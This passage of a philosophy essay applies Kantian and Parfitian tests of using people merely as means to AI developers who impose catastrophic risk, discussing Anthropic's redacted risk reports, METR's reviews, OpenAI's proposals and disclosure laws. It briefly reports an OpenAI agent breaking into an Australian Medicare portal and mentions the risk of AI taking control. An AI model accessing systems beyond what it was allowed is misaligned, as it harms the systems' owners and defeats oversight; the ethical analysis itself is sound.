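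Kleingeld points out that this departs significantly from Kant, who wrote "never". The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews critic adds that Kerstein does not rule out genuine moral dilemmas, which Kant's system was meant to exclude. A practical worry for AI is that if large enough benefits can outweigh the ban, the ban protects people least from whoever promises the most. At present, AI developers themselves make many of these promises.

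### What developers have shown they would give up

On Parfit's account, whether developers treat people merely as a means depends on what they would give up to spare those people. A good cause alone is not evidence that they would give up anything, since the first scientist might be looking for a cure for cancer. Amodei gives personal reasons for working on AI. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he himself survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. This history makes it easy to believe that he wants to save patients, but it is weaker evidence of what he would refuse to do to the people his company puts at risk.

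His calls for restraint are more relevant. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that Anthropic had tried to put "prudence over profit", and that developers must now slow the improvement of AI models so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* reports that he called the pace of development a warning sign. But a company sacrifices little by calling for everyone to slow down until it slows its own development.

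Anthropic slowed down a little at the end of November. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the main reasons were to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers a thief could copy to obtain the whole model. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

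This is better evidence than an essay, because six weeks matter in a race. Like the second scientist, Anthropic accepted a less effective way of getting what it wants. But the delay is short, and a company has ordinary commercial reasons to protect its weights. We also can't infer from the delay what Anthropic would do if six weeks were not enough and a rival was about to overtake it.

OpenAI's evidence consists mostly of promises. In September, Altman said that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast the company moves, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI labs agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people,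 with safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

This proposal has roughly the form Parfit's test needs, because under such limits OpenAI would have to hold back more capable AI until the safeguards were ready. Anyone who makes the proposal sincerely does not regard people as mere tools. But a developer could sincerely want people to stay in control and still train a system that has a 5% chance of taking control. To bear on the standard case, the proposal would have to specify how large a risk would make OpenAI stop.

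OpenAI's statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, gives human control as a reason both to limit AI and to keep building it, and calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". It describes AI development through commercial, national and human "lenses", which are close to the three motives in the standard case. Parfit's test depends on which motive would win if they conflicted. OpenAI calls human control part of its core belief, which suggests that the human motive would win, but so far it has given up very little for that belief. Proposing limits on every lab is weaker evidence that the human motive would win than stopping alone would be, because such limits would also hold back OpenAI's rivals.

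Landymore compares the warning to a headline from *The Onion*, since Altman runs one of the companies that could do something about the pace. Umoh's *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* makes a similar complaint about AI leaders generally. But a developer who gives such warnings need not be a hypocrite. They may honestly believe that stopping alone would achieve nothing, and Parfit's test allows for concern that someone has never had to act on. Outsiders then have little evidence beyond the developer's word.

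On this evidence, the companies' leaders are more like the bandits, whose principles limited what they took, than like the gangster. Having such principles is enough to pass Parfit's test, but people who pass it can still do harm, as the bandits did when they took a ring from Parfit's mother.

Kleingeld's test gives a different result, and more evidence of good motives would not change it. Anthropic alone decided on the six-week delay, and could have chosen six days. Outside checks would improve on this, and Altman has backed independent auditors, according to Kanchwala in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. But an auditor can warn a company that its system is unsafe without anyone asking the people at risk whether they agree to the remaining danger.

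### Whose benefit the mission serves

The defence also assumes that the people at risk are the people the developer wants to help. *Suicidal Compassion*, a guest commentary published by AI Frontiers in September 2026, disputes this. It claims that a large fraction of people involved in AI development hold or lean towards total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise the sum of well-being across all sentient beings. If AI systems became sentient and could be much happier than humans, a consistent total utilitarian might want to give them most of the world's resources, or even let them replace us. Such a person might accept a risk of human extinction out of compassion for minds that do not exist yet.

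As evidence, AI Frontiers cites an estimate by the researcher Andrew Critch that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior, and about another 5% because they think AI will simply be fitter to survive. The essay also describes ties between senior staff, especially at Anthropic, and effective altruism, a movement it calls utilitarian-aligned. It also cites a paper by the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom that describes a compromise in which extremely happy AIs receive 99.99% of resources and humans keep 0.01%.

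This is weak evidence of why any particular developer is building AI. Critch's figures are one person's estimate for the whole profession, not for the people who run the companies. Some of the evidence about Anthropic is marriages and shared houses, which show who knows whom but not what anyone intends. AI Frontiers concedes that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse human extinction. It also says that effective altruists lead the alignment work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the purpose of that work is to keep AI systems doing what people want.

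Altman has rejected the idea outright. Kanchwala quotes him as saying that OpenAI is "unapologetically on team humanity", and EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026) reports that he and Brockman agree that giving AI control would be a "terrible idea". The essay's concern, though, is a forced choice in which guaranteeing human survival means giving up an enormous amount of future happiness. That is a fair concern about committed utilitarians, but nobody has shown that they would be the ones choosing.

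Suppose, though, that a developer did have this motive. Its maxim would be to risk everyone's life so that the future could contain more happy minds. The people at risk would no longer be the ones it hoped to benefit, so the benevolent version would lose its most attractive feature. On Nelson's account, this would clearly be mere use, because the developer would treat living people as something to exchange for more happiness.

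The developer might still pass Parfit's test. A utilitarian counts everyone's well-being and would not hurt people for nothing, so a moral belief limits what the utilitarian would do to them. If someone willing to let humanity die out for a large enough gain can pass, the test seems too easy.

### The three versions of the standard case

The profit version fares badly on every account. On Parfit's, a developer that would accept any level of danger for enough money treats people merely as a means, but one that accepts a 5% risk and would refuse 10% out of concern for people may not, for the same reason that the bandits did not. It still acts wrongly under the Harm Principle, assuming that the principle covers risks, because making more money could not justify so great a danger. The developer also makes nothing conditional on consent, puts money above people, and offers no benefit that could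 outweigh the ban in Kerstein's account. Kleingeld would recognise a complaint even from people it endangers without using. Kleingeld says that speeding for fun uses nobody but is strictly forbidden, because one can do it only on an impermissible maxim, and risking strangers' lives for money seems no better.

In the strategic version, a developer might care deeply about its compatriots and not at all about foreigners. On Parfit's account, it could then treat foreigners but not compatriots merely as a means, even though both face the same danger. The Harm Principle and Kerstein's view could permit the gamble if the developer's lead were the only way to prevent a worse catastrophe, but not if the developer just wanted to win. On Kleingeld's account, the developer uses people merely as a means either way, since it would go ahead without their consent.

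A sincere developer in the benevolent version does not treat people merely as a means in Parfit's sense. Whether it acts wrongly depends on the Harm Principle, and so partly on whether running this risk is the only way to get the benefits. Amodei's own statement that progress "will still seem fast" after a slowdown counts against the companies here. If a slower and safer route leads to the same cures, the extra danger of the faster one is unnecessary, and imposing it is wrong under the Harm Principle even if the cures are very valuable. On Kerstein's view, the answer also depends on how valuable the benefits are. Nelson's account is harder to apply, because this developer does not obviously value a private goal above humanity, but it does make a decision for people who had some claim to share in it. For Kleingeld, the benevolence makes no difference. If the developer uses people and would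 have gone ahead without their consent, it uses them merely as a means, even if the gamble succeeds and they are all glad the developer took it.

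## Whether affected people could refuse: O'Neill's test and secrecy

Even a developer that cares about the people it endangers may leave them no chance to refuse. The Kant scholars Onora O'Neill and Christine Korsgaard argue that the false promise in the *Groundwork* is wrong for this reason, since the borrower arranges things so that the lender can neither agree to what is really happening nor refuse it. This is called the possible consent reading because the test is whether people are in a position to consent, not whether they do. Applied to AI, it makes developers' motives matter less than what they tell people and what people can do once they know.

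### Knowledge and power

O'Neill (2004) holds in *A Kantian Approach to Famine Relief* that we use people as mere means when we involve them in a plan to which "they could not in principle consent". Kant's client and mason each know what the other is doing and go along with it, but the lender cannot consent to the borrower's real maxim because he does not know it. Kleingeld quotes another of O'Neill's formulations, that we use someone as a mere means when we act on a maxim "that the other cannot also adopt".

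A person can consent only if they can also refuse and their refusal would make a difference. The philosopher Samuel Kahn (2014), in *Defending the possible consent interpretation from actual attacks*, cites a passage in which O'Neill says that if someone hears an objection and proceeds anyway, any consent they then obtain is "spurious".

In *The Right to Lie*, Korsgaard (1986) names two conditions for possible consent: "knowledge of what is going on and some power over the proceedings". Consent can therefore be impossible even when the other person wouldn't mind. Suppose a thief steals something its owner had bought as a present for the thief. The owner may not be annoyed, but the thief still uses the owner as a mere means, because a theft gives the owner nothing to agree to.

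Korsgaard turns this into a test. An action fails if it could no longer be the same action once the other person knew what you were trying to do and could stop you. A lie fails because it deceives only people who don't know that it is a lie. Coercion fails because someone who could refuse to hand over money, but did so anyway, would be giving it freely. Coercion doesn't need secrecy, and O'Neill remarks that it can be "brutally plain". Korsgaard concludes that coercion and deception are the most basic ways of wronging people. A coercer treats someone's person as a tool, and a deceiver treats someone's reason as one by looking for whatever will make it produce the desired result.

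### Parfit's and Kleingeld's objections

Parfit thinks deceiving someone can be perfectly innocent. In a case he calls Deadly Knowledge, you ask a friend whether Grey committed a certain murder. Grey did, but if you knew this, you could not hide it from Grey, who would then murder you too, so your friend lies to you. The friend could not have asked your permission without giving away the truth, but Parfit regards this as a technical problem. If you could erase particular memories, you could agree to the lie and then forget the conversation. He thinks only "a moral idiot" would refuse to tell the lie because you lack this ability.

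Parfit considers two general principles that the possible consent reading might rely on. Under the Choice-Giving Principle, it is wrong to deny people the opportunity to choose how we treat them. This permits too much, because when we cannot communicate with people, we do not deny them any opportunity, and so we could do things to them that we know they would refuse. The Veto Principle rules this out by forbidding us to treat people in any way that they do not consent to, or would not consent to if they had the chance.

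Parfit's Earthquake case counts against both principles. You and a stranger, Black, are trapped in collapsing wreckage, and rescuers can save either Black's life or your leg. It is permissible for them to save Black without your consent. Ordinary life has many similar cases. We can marry the person someone else loves, or advise a publisher to reject someone's book, without giving the rival or the author a say.

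Parfit's next objection matters most for AI. When an act would significantly affect several people, we cannot let more than one of them decide, and often there is no option that all of them would accept. Both principles then imply that we act wrongly whatever we do. Building a dangerous AI system affects everyone, but not building it also affects a patient whose disease it would have cured. If everyone had a veto, neither choice would be permissible. Parfit concludes that Kant must have been asking what people could *rationally* consent to.

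Kleingeld thinks O'Neill's test covers too many people, because it requires that everyone the action affects be able to agree to the maxim. In the drowning case, the swimmer cannot agree to the bystander's policy of never helping, so the swimmer counts as used under the test.

Kleingeld thinks Korsgaard's test has the opposite fault. Suppose a surgeon kills one person for organs that will save five. A radical altruist might have consented to the same action. Because the nature of the action does not rule out consent, Korsgaard's test does not condemn it, even when the victim refuses.

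### What O'Neill and Korsgaard can reply

O'Neill's best reply is that the test applies to the maxim underlying an action, not to every detail, so people don't need a veto over each act. We could not possibly give them a chance to accept or reject every aspect of what we do. Someone who lies to a friend about a surprise party wants to please the friend, and the friend can share that aim. In Deadly Knowledge, the maxim is to protect you from a murderer. In Earthquake, it is to save a life rather than a leg, and you could adopt that maxim even though you would lose your leg.

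Kahn admits that this may seem sophistical, and people can describe their underlying maxims in ways that suit them. An AI developer might say that its real maxim is to cure diseases and that the danger is a detail. O'Neill answers in her essay on famine that the formula of humanity applies to the intention on which a person really acts, not to "some prettified version that one may avow". Her example is a couple who use no contraception and insist that they never meant to have more children. Unless they are amazingly ignorant, we do not believe that this was their real intention. A catastrophe with a 5% chance is less predictable than a pregnancy, but a developer that knows the figure and goes ahead has accepted that risk, so an honest statement of its maxim has to include it.

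O'Neill also thinks that whether consent is possible depends on surrounding conditions, such as whether one party is desperate. Kahn uses this to answer the complaint that O'Neill's test would forbid the police to arrest anyone who objects. Without laws and people to enforce them, the strong could force others to agree to anything, so some use of force may be necessary for consent to be possible.

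Korsgaard instead accepts that every lie fails the formula of humanity, but treats the formula as an ideal that we cannot always live up to when others behave badly. On her view, you may lie to a murderer who comes to the door looking for your friend. Developers often say they face ruthless rivals, so they might claim the same exception. But Korsgaard allows the lie because the murderer is already using deception, and a farmer in Malawi has not deceived or threatened anyone. At most, her exception would let developers mislead rivals who were trying to deceive them.

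Kleingeld's objection to O'Neill is harder to answer. O'Neill could limit the test to people whom an agent involves in a plan. That would exclude the drowning swimmer, but it would also exclude the farmer, who has no part in a developer's plans. It seems better to keep the wider test and give up the claim that everyone who has no chance to refuse is treated merely as a means. The farmer can still complain of having had no chance to refuse, whether or not anyone has used the farmer.

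### Lying, withholding and not knowing

A developer would clearly fail the test if it told the public its system was safe while believing the system had a 5% chance of killing everyone. It is harder to judge a developer that says only true things. O'Neill discusses Europeans who "purchased" valuable land with trinkets from people who did not understand exclusive property rights or mineral rights. The buyers could have done this without saying anything false, but the sellers did not know what they were giving up, so they could not really consent.

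Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 is a less clear case. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up in its research from AI but put it below a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also saw a private version. There, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but that a speed-up above two was plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

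The public sentence matched Anthropic's best guess, so it was not a lie. But it left out how close the guess was to two and how uncertain the company was. The omission matters because readers use such statements to judge how soon more dangerous systems might arrive. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own early-warning threshold. Korsgaard thinks that even choosing what to emphasize can be a way of controlling people, if we do it to make sure they react as we want. The wording alone does not show that Anthropic had that motive.

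In November, Anthropic withheld information more openly. It had given METR extensive access to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research, but kept the right to redact anything not public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say whether its findings depended on the missing evidence. It also listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

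Readers of METR's assessment are therefore much better off than the lender in Kant's example, because they know that something is missing. Wright (2019), a doctoral dissertation on Kant and truthfulness, argues that consent must be informed as well as uncoerced, and that informed consent requires access to expert knowledge that people can rationally trust. Most people could not interpret Anthropic's internal data, so a trustworthy evaluator's judgement may be more useful to them than the data. Other experts lose more from not seeing the data, since they cannot check whether METR drew the right conclusion.

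Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, because if racing makes AI more dangerous, publishing methods that speed up the race could harm the people whom disclosure is supposed to help. Developers can make similar arguments for keeping their models' weights or unrepaired security flaws secret. But a company would also want to keep information from rivals for commercial reasons, and outsiders cannot tell how much Anthropic would have redacted for safety alone. The argument also does not justify withholding information that would not help anyone build a model, such as an estimate by a company's own staff that the chance of catastrophe is 5%.

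The delay before Australia learned of a breach of one of its Medicare data portals is harder to defend. An OpenAI agent got into the portal in June 2026, and the government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". A company may reasonably keep a security flaw from the public until it is repaired, but that doesn't justify keeping it from the government whose portal it is. For as long as OpenAI knew about the breach and did not report it, Australia had no chance to investigate, protest or demand changes.

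Some US states no longer leave such decisions entirely to the companies. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. These laws make it harder for companies to stay silent when it would benefit them. But the companies must report incidents only to state officials, not to everyone at risk, such as people in Australia.

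Developers cannot disclose what they don't know, and they cannot fully explain why their models behave as they do. METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain about it. A developer in this position deceives no one by failing to give the true probability of a catastrophe, but it can still tell people that it doesn't know. People can refuse a risk even if nobody can calculate the odds, so admitting ignorance gives them much of what they need to decide. Ignorance is a poor excuse if the developer avoided a test because it feared the result, or if it reassured people without good grounds.

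### When people know and still cannot refuse

Suppose a developer publishes everything it knows about the danger, and the farmer in Malawi reads it. The farmer now meets Korsgaard's first condition but has no more power than before. A mugger's victim may also understand the situation perfectly. Unlike the mugger, the developer does not threaten the farmer to get something, but both have made a plan that goes ahead whatever the other person says.

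Disclosure gives some people power. Jacob Coxon could resign from Anthropic because he knew what he was helping to build. Customers can take their business elsewhere, and voters in California can press for stricter laws. But resigning ends Coxon's contribution, not his exposure to the danger, and the farmer has no job at Anthropic to leave and no vote in California.

Korsgaard asks for only "some" power, which need not be a veto. She writes that a good end is in effect one that everyone gets to "cast a vote on". This is a promising answer to Parfit, because eight billion people can all vote on a question even though they cannot all get their way. But Korsgaard also quotes Kant's remark that each citizen must be free to express "his objections or even his veto", so a vote may not be enough. At a minimum, the vote would have to be able to change what happens. A developer that consulted the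 whole world and then trained its system regardless would have given people information and a chance to complain, but no power.

The developer could answer that it did not make the farmer powerless. No institution exists through which humanity could vote on AI, and a company can hardly create one alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a version of the test that would support this defence, on which we use people merely as means only if we made them unable to consent. But this version implies that someone who sexually assaults a person drugged by somebody else does not use the victim merely as a means. The attacker still exploits the victim's helplessness, and not having caused it is no excuse. A developer that would have to stop if the people at risk could refuse also relies on their helplessness, even if it wishes they had more say.

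### Whether AI plans depend on secrecy

Kant himself proposed a test of secrecy in an appendix to his 1795 essay *Perpetual Peace*. It holds that actions that concern other people's rights are wrong "if their maxim is incompatible with publicity" (as translated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity*, 2005). He means a maxim that can succeed only if the agent keeps it secret, because everyone would oppose it if it were announced. He thinks they could only oppose it because it threatens everyone with injustice.

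In one of Kant's examples, a large state wants to absorb a small one that divides its territory. If the large state announced this maxim, other small states would unite against it, or rival powers would compete for the small one. Kant takes the need for secrecy as a sign that the maxim is unjust.

The principle does not forbid every secret. If the police announced the date of a raid on the mafia, they would find nobody there, but that does not make the raid unjust, because they can openly defend a general policy of surprise raids. Korsgaard similarly points out that you could announce a policy of lying to murderers and still deceive the one at your door, who assumes you don't know he is a murderer. The encyclopedia suggests that even a government's refusal to say whether a document exists can pass the test if the public has discussed the permitted reasons for secrecy and there are procedural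 checks.

Anthropic's stated reason for its redactions passes the basic test, because the company announced it and the redactions still worked. METR's right to describe what was missing is also a check on those redactions. But Anthropic, not the public, decided what counted as a good enough reason. A policy of hiding breaches to avoid regulation would fail the test, because announcing it would invite regulation.

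Some utilitarians would disagree with Kant about this. Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, thought that an act could be right if done in secret and wrong if done openly, and that it might be best to keep this doctrine fairly secret too. A benevolent developer might reason the same way if it thought frightened people would reject a gamble that was good for them. On Kant's principle, the developer's need to hide the gamble would count against taking it.

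The main plan, to build more capable AI despite the danger, does not seem to depend on secrecy. Evan Hubinger's estimate, the warning in Anthropic's prospectus and OpenAI's admission about self-improvement are all public, and none of them stopped the work. The strategic version of the standard case is the most likely to fail Kant's test, because a state that meant to use AI to overpower its rivals would have the same reason for secrecy as the large state in Kant's example. A state that only wanted to avoid falling behind could say so openly.

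Kant himself says that passing the test does not show that a plan is just, because someone with decidedly superior power has no need to hide anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the stronger a despot is, the more of their maxims can pass. Developers may be able to speak frankly about the danger partly because the people who hear them cannot stop them.

One way around this problem is to ask how an ideal, rational public would respond, which is how the encyclopedia interprets Kant's principle. Such a public would surely reject a maxim of risking everyone's life to make one company richer. It might not reject the benevolent version as readily, because its members would want cures as well as safety. They would have to decide whether the cures were worth the risk, and they could not do that from the developer's maxim alone.

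## Parfit's test: what people could rationally consent to

Derek Parfit thinks Kant's remark about consent concerns what people have reason to accept, which a public also needs to know when deciding whether cures are worth a risk. People who say "I can't possibly consent to that" usually mean that they have decisive reasons to refuse, rather than that nobody gave them the chance to consent. Parfit therefore reads Kant as holding the Rational Consent Principle, under which it is wrong to treat people in any way to which they could not rationally consent. On this principle, people who never had a say may have no complaint, provided they would have had sufficient reason to agree.

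Parfit finds some support for this in the *Groundwork*. Kant says that other people must be able to share the agent's end, and if they simply got to decide, there would be no need to ask whether they could share it. Kant also offers attacks on people's freedom and property as clearer examples than the false promise, and robbery victims usually know what is happening to them. *Parfit, Humanity and Consent* (2011), a blog commentary on the lectures in which Parfit first set out the principle, describes his reading as an improvement on O'Neill's and Korsgaard's, but notes that the principle has little content until someone explains what makes consent rational.

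### Where reasons come from

Consent, in the sense Parfit needs, is an attitude rather than the act of saying yes. *The Superfluity of Hypothetical Consent* (2010), which discusses his later book *On What Matters*, explains that you consent if you would let the other person go ahead if you had power over their choice. You could do this *rationally* if you would have sufficient reason to do it, given all the relevant facts. If walnuts would kill you, you have a reason to avoid them even if nobody has told you about your allergy, so agreeing to a walnut cake would not show that you could rationally consent to it.

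Parfit thinks reasons come from facts about what is worth wanting or doing. Many philosophers and most economists think they come from desires, so people have most reason to do whatever gets them what they want. One of Parfit's arguments against this view, summarised in Suikkanen's *Introduction* (2009), is that someone could know all the facts and still have no desire to avoid a future of pure agony. If avoiding it would not serve any of this person's other desires, a desire-based theory implies that they have no reason to avoid it, which is hard to believe.

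Our own well-being and other people's are both worth caring about, but when they conflict, there is often no precise truth about which matters more. Parfit concludes that we can often rationally choose either what is best for ourselves or what is impartially best (best when everyone's well-being counts equally), because we have sufficient reason for either choice.

We can apply the principle to Earthquake, a case in which rescuers can save either Black's life or your leg. You could rationally choose to keep your leg, but you could also rationally give it up to save Black's life. If Black is young and can expect a good life, she could not rationally consent to die to save a stranger's leg. Saving Black is therefore the only act you could both rationally consent to.

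If all reasons were self-interested, you could not rationally consent to losing your leg, Black could not rationally consent to dying, and the rescuers would act wrongly whatever they did. Desire-based theories have the same result if each of you wants to be the one saved. Parfit accepts that anyone who holds either view of reasons must reject the principle.

Parfit says that when we apply the principle, we must set aside our beliefs about which acts are wrong and count only our other reasons. This is his reply to the objection that he thinks you could rationally give up your leg only because he already believes the rescuers should save Black. The principle can then give results that contradict our moral beliefs, so it does not merely repeat them.

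### Unconditional consent, given in advance

As it stands, the principle has a dangerous gap. A rapist could appeal to it by saying that his victim could have rationally consented to sex with him. Even if that were true, it would not excuse him, because she did not consent and could not rationally have agreed to sex *without her consent*.

But if we always add "without her consent" to the description of what someone does, nobody could rationally consent to anything that others do without asking. The principle would then amount to the Veto Principle, which Parfit rejects.

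Parfit's solution is to revise the principle so that it allows us to treat people in some way only if they could rationally have given unconditional consent to it beforehand. Consent is unconditional when people cannot withdraw it if they change their minds.

People could seldom rationally give this kind of consent to sex, because what the act is like for them depends greatly on whether they are willing at the time. But before anaesthetics, patients could rationally tell a surgeon to carry on whatever they screamed later, because they knew that pain would distort their judgement. You could also rationally tell the rescuers to save Black even if you later changed your mind, since losing your leg would not be much worse for you if you had become unwilling. So the revised principle protects a person's actual refusal mainly where being unwilling makes the treatment much worse.

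### Why the principle permits killing White

In Bridge, the only way to save five people from a runaway train is to drop White in front of it. Parfit argues as follows:

1. The Rational Consent Principle requires us to treat people only in ways to which they could rationally consent.
2. White could rationally consent to our killing her as a means of saving the five.
3. So the principle permits us to kill her, even if she does not in fact consent.
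4. We do not treat people merely as a means if this principle governs how we treat them.
5. So the ban on treating people merely as a means permits the killing too.

Parfit's defence of the claim about White's consent starts with Lifeboat. If White could decide where the boat went, she could rationally send it to the five and drown. In Tunnel, she could rationally switch the train towards herself, since dying that way would be no worse for her. In Bridge, she could rationally jump. If she could rationally kill herself to save the five, Parfit says, she could rationally consent to our killing her. She would have no reason to prefer dying as a side effect to dying as a means. If anything, he adds, dying as a means would be better, because her death would at least do some good.

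Parfit says that killing White by opening the trap-door may well be wrong, but that these two Kantian principles do not explain why. The Rational Consent Principle may even *require* us to kill her, because it would be wrong to spare her if the five could not rationally consent to our letting them die for her sake. Parfit admits that many people would find this hard to believe.

Parfit finds the same difficulty in ordinary loyalties. If you had to choose between saving Black's life and saving your own child's leg, Black might not be able to rationally consent to your saving the leg. The principle would then require you to let your child lose it. Parfit suggests that we could weaken the principle so that a lack of possible rational consent counts strongly against an act, but something else, such as a parent's special obligation, might outweigh it.

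Some people doubt that anyone could rationally consent to being killed as a means. The most questionable step seems to be the one from jumping to being dropped, because someone who is dropped has her life taken by others instead of giving it up herself. On the revised principle, we have to ask whether White could rationally agree in advance to being dropped even if she later begged us not to do it. A critic could say that this is more like rape than like losing a leg, because being sacrificed against your will is very different from sacrificing yourself.

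Parfit could reply that White dies at the same moment either way, and that a few seconds of terror matter little compared with five lives. He seems to be right if we count only how badly things go for White and the others. The critic will want to add that White has been wronged, but Parfit's method excludes beliefs about wrongness when determining what people could rationally choose. If being dropped is much worse than jumping only because it wrongs her, the test cannot take account of the difference.

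### From single acts to principles

The Rational Consent Principle applies to one act at a time. Parfit then looks for a test of general principles, starting with Kant's Formula of Universal Law. This formula requires each of us to act only on maxims that we could also will to be universal laws. Parfit thinks it needs two revisions.

One of Parfit's revisions to Kant concerns maxims. An egoist whose only maxim is "Do whatever would be best for me" could not rationally will everyone to act on it, because he would suffer from other people's egoism. Kant's formula therefore implies that he acts wrongly even when he saves a drowning child in the hope of a reward. Parfit thinks this is plainly false, and proposes that we consider what people intentionally do instead of their general policies.

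The other concerns who does the willing. A white hotel owner who turned away black guests during segregation could have rationally willed that every hotel owner do the same, because nobody was going to do it to him. Likewise, the rich could rationally will that no rich person give to the poor. To condemn such people, we have to ask what *everyone* could rationally will, including the people they exclude. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon proposed this as a reading of Kant. Parfit accepts it only as an improvement, since Kant states the formula nearly twenty times without mentioning what everyone could will.

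With these changes, Parfit reaches the Kantian Contractualist Formula: everyone ought to follow the principles whose universal acceptance everyone could rationally will. Each person imagines choosing the principles that everyone will accept, while knowing who they are and what they stand to lose. Since nobody needs anyone else's agreement, the powerful cannot hold out for better terms.

What people could rationally consent to sometimes changes when the test is applied to principles instead of acts. A woman could rationally, and generously, consent to a smaller share of something so that a stranger could have more. But she could not rationally choose a principle that gave all women smaller shares, because she would have no reason to want other women to lose out.

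The change may also protect people from being killed for their organs. If a healthy young man could rationally give his life for five patients, the Rational Consent Principle would not forbid a surgeon to kill him for them. Allan Gibbard, reviewing *On What Matters* in the London Review of Books, points out that a rule allowing such killings would spread terror and encourage abuse if people generally accepted it. The world would presumably be better without that rule, so a test of principles can rule out such killings even if a test of single acts allows them.

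### How the formula leads to consequentialism

Rule consequentialists hold that we ought to act on the principles whose acceptance would make things go best. Kant is usually seen as the great opponent of such views, but Parfit argues that the Kantian formula supports this one:

- We ought to act on the principles whose universal acceptance everyone could rationally choose.
- Everyone could rationally choose whatever they would have sufficient reason to choose.
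- Everyone would have sufficient reason to choose the principles whose acceptance would make things go best.
- There are no other principles that everyone would have sufficient reason to choose.

If all this is true, we ought to act on these principles. Parfit uses "best" to mean what everyone would have most reason to want from an impartial point of view. People may also have impartial reasons to want benefits to go to those who are worse off, so what is best need not be the greatest total happiness.

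The convergence depends above all on the claim that *everyone*, including people for whom the best principles will be terrible, would have sufficient reason to choose them. Parfit imagines one such person, Blue, who will die young along with the people she loves if everyone accepts these principles. But because the principles would apply to everyone, now and in the future, choosing them would save several million others from dying young. Parfit thinks Blue could rationally choose them even if she had reason to give a stranger's well-being only a millionth of the weight she gives her own.

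To make such enormous ratios seem less strange, Parfit imagines a referendum on taxing a hundred million rich people $10,000 each to help the world's poorest. A rich voter who cast the deciding vote for the tax would lose $10,000, but the poor would gain a hundred million times as much. The voter would have sufficient reason to vote for the tax unless they had no reason at all to care about strangers. The argument therefore fails if all reasons are self-interested.

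Parfit also has to show that there are no other principles everyone could rationally consent to. Any principles whose acceptance would make things go much worse would be bad for some people, who would have both personal and impartial reasons to reject them.

The claim about Blue is in tension with one of the attractions of Parfit's formula. He recommends requiring unanimity because it protects people from bearing great burdens just to give others a larger total of benefits. Parfit grants that Blue has strong personal reasons to refuse, and that refusing might also be rational. But her refusal would not block the outcome, because the formula requires only that she *could* rationally have agreed.

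The Rational Consent Principle offers even less protection. Parfit believes that whenever an act would make things go best, everyone it affects could rationally consent to it, so the principle would never rule out such an act. Act consequentialists, who think that each act should make things go as well as possible, could therefore accept the principle. The Kantian Contractualist Formula gives Parfit a reason to reject act consequentialism, because things would probably go worse if everyone believed in it.

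### Whether this is still Kant

Kleingeld objects that Kant never says we may kill, steal or make false promises as long as the victim could rationally consent. Parfit relies on Kant's remark that the lender "cannot possibly" agree, but that remark fits other readings equally well. As Kleingeld says in the 2024 reply to critics, people who could not possibly consent do not actually consent either. Kant also condemns theft without exception, which is hard to explain if its wrongness depends on whether the owner had good reason to hand over the property.

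Kleingeld develops this last point against Claudia Blöser, who also defends a rational consent reading. On this reading, a rich miser has a duty to help people in need, so he could rationally consent to your taking some of his money to give them. Stealing from misers for a good cause would then be permissible, and the strict duty not to steal would disappear. Blöser argues that Kant's formula protects people's rational nature, not whatever they happen to want, so a refusal that comes from mere inclination does not have the same authority. Kleingeld replies that Kant wanted people to be free from one another's discretion. Kant's remedy for poverty was a just state with public welfare, which would leave nobody dependent on charity or "moral vigilantism".

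Kleingeld's reading seems to be the better account of what Kant meant by using someone merely as a means. Parfit can concede much of it, because he is more interested in what Kant's ideas can become. In *Responses*, he replies to the philosopher Simon Kirchin that dropping Kant's appeal to maxims is like throwing a ship's cargo overboard to save the passengers and crew.

Some Kantians think Parfit has discarded what is essential to Kant's ethics. According to Suikkanen, Seiriol Morgan argues that for Kant, rational willing means not contradicting oneself. On this view, someone who wills that nobody ever help anyone contradicts themselves, because this would undermine their own freedom, which they are committed to simply by having a will. Morgan thinks this reasoning has no consequentialist implications because it does not add up benefits. Gibbard, who finds Parfit's argument largely successful,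 answers that none of the philosophers who comment on Parfit in *On What Matters* offers a truly Kantian alternative to Parfit's project.

### Critics of the convergence argument

Other critics accept Parfit's account of reasons but doubt that it supports his conclusions. Michael Otsuka points out that Parfit puts few limits on what could count as best. Perhaps everyone has most impartial reason to want a principle that forbids killing one person even to prevent several other killings. Parfit would then have to call this principle consequentialist, although consequentialists are known for rejecting such constraints. Kantians and consequentialists would then agree mainly because the term "consequentialist" had been broadened.

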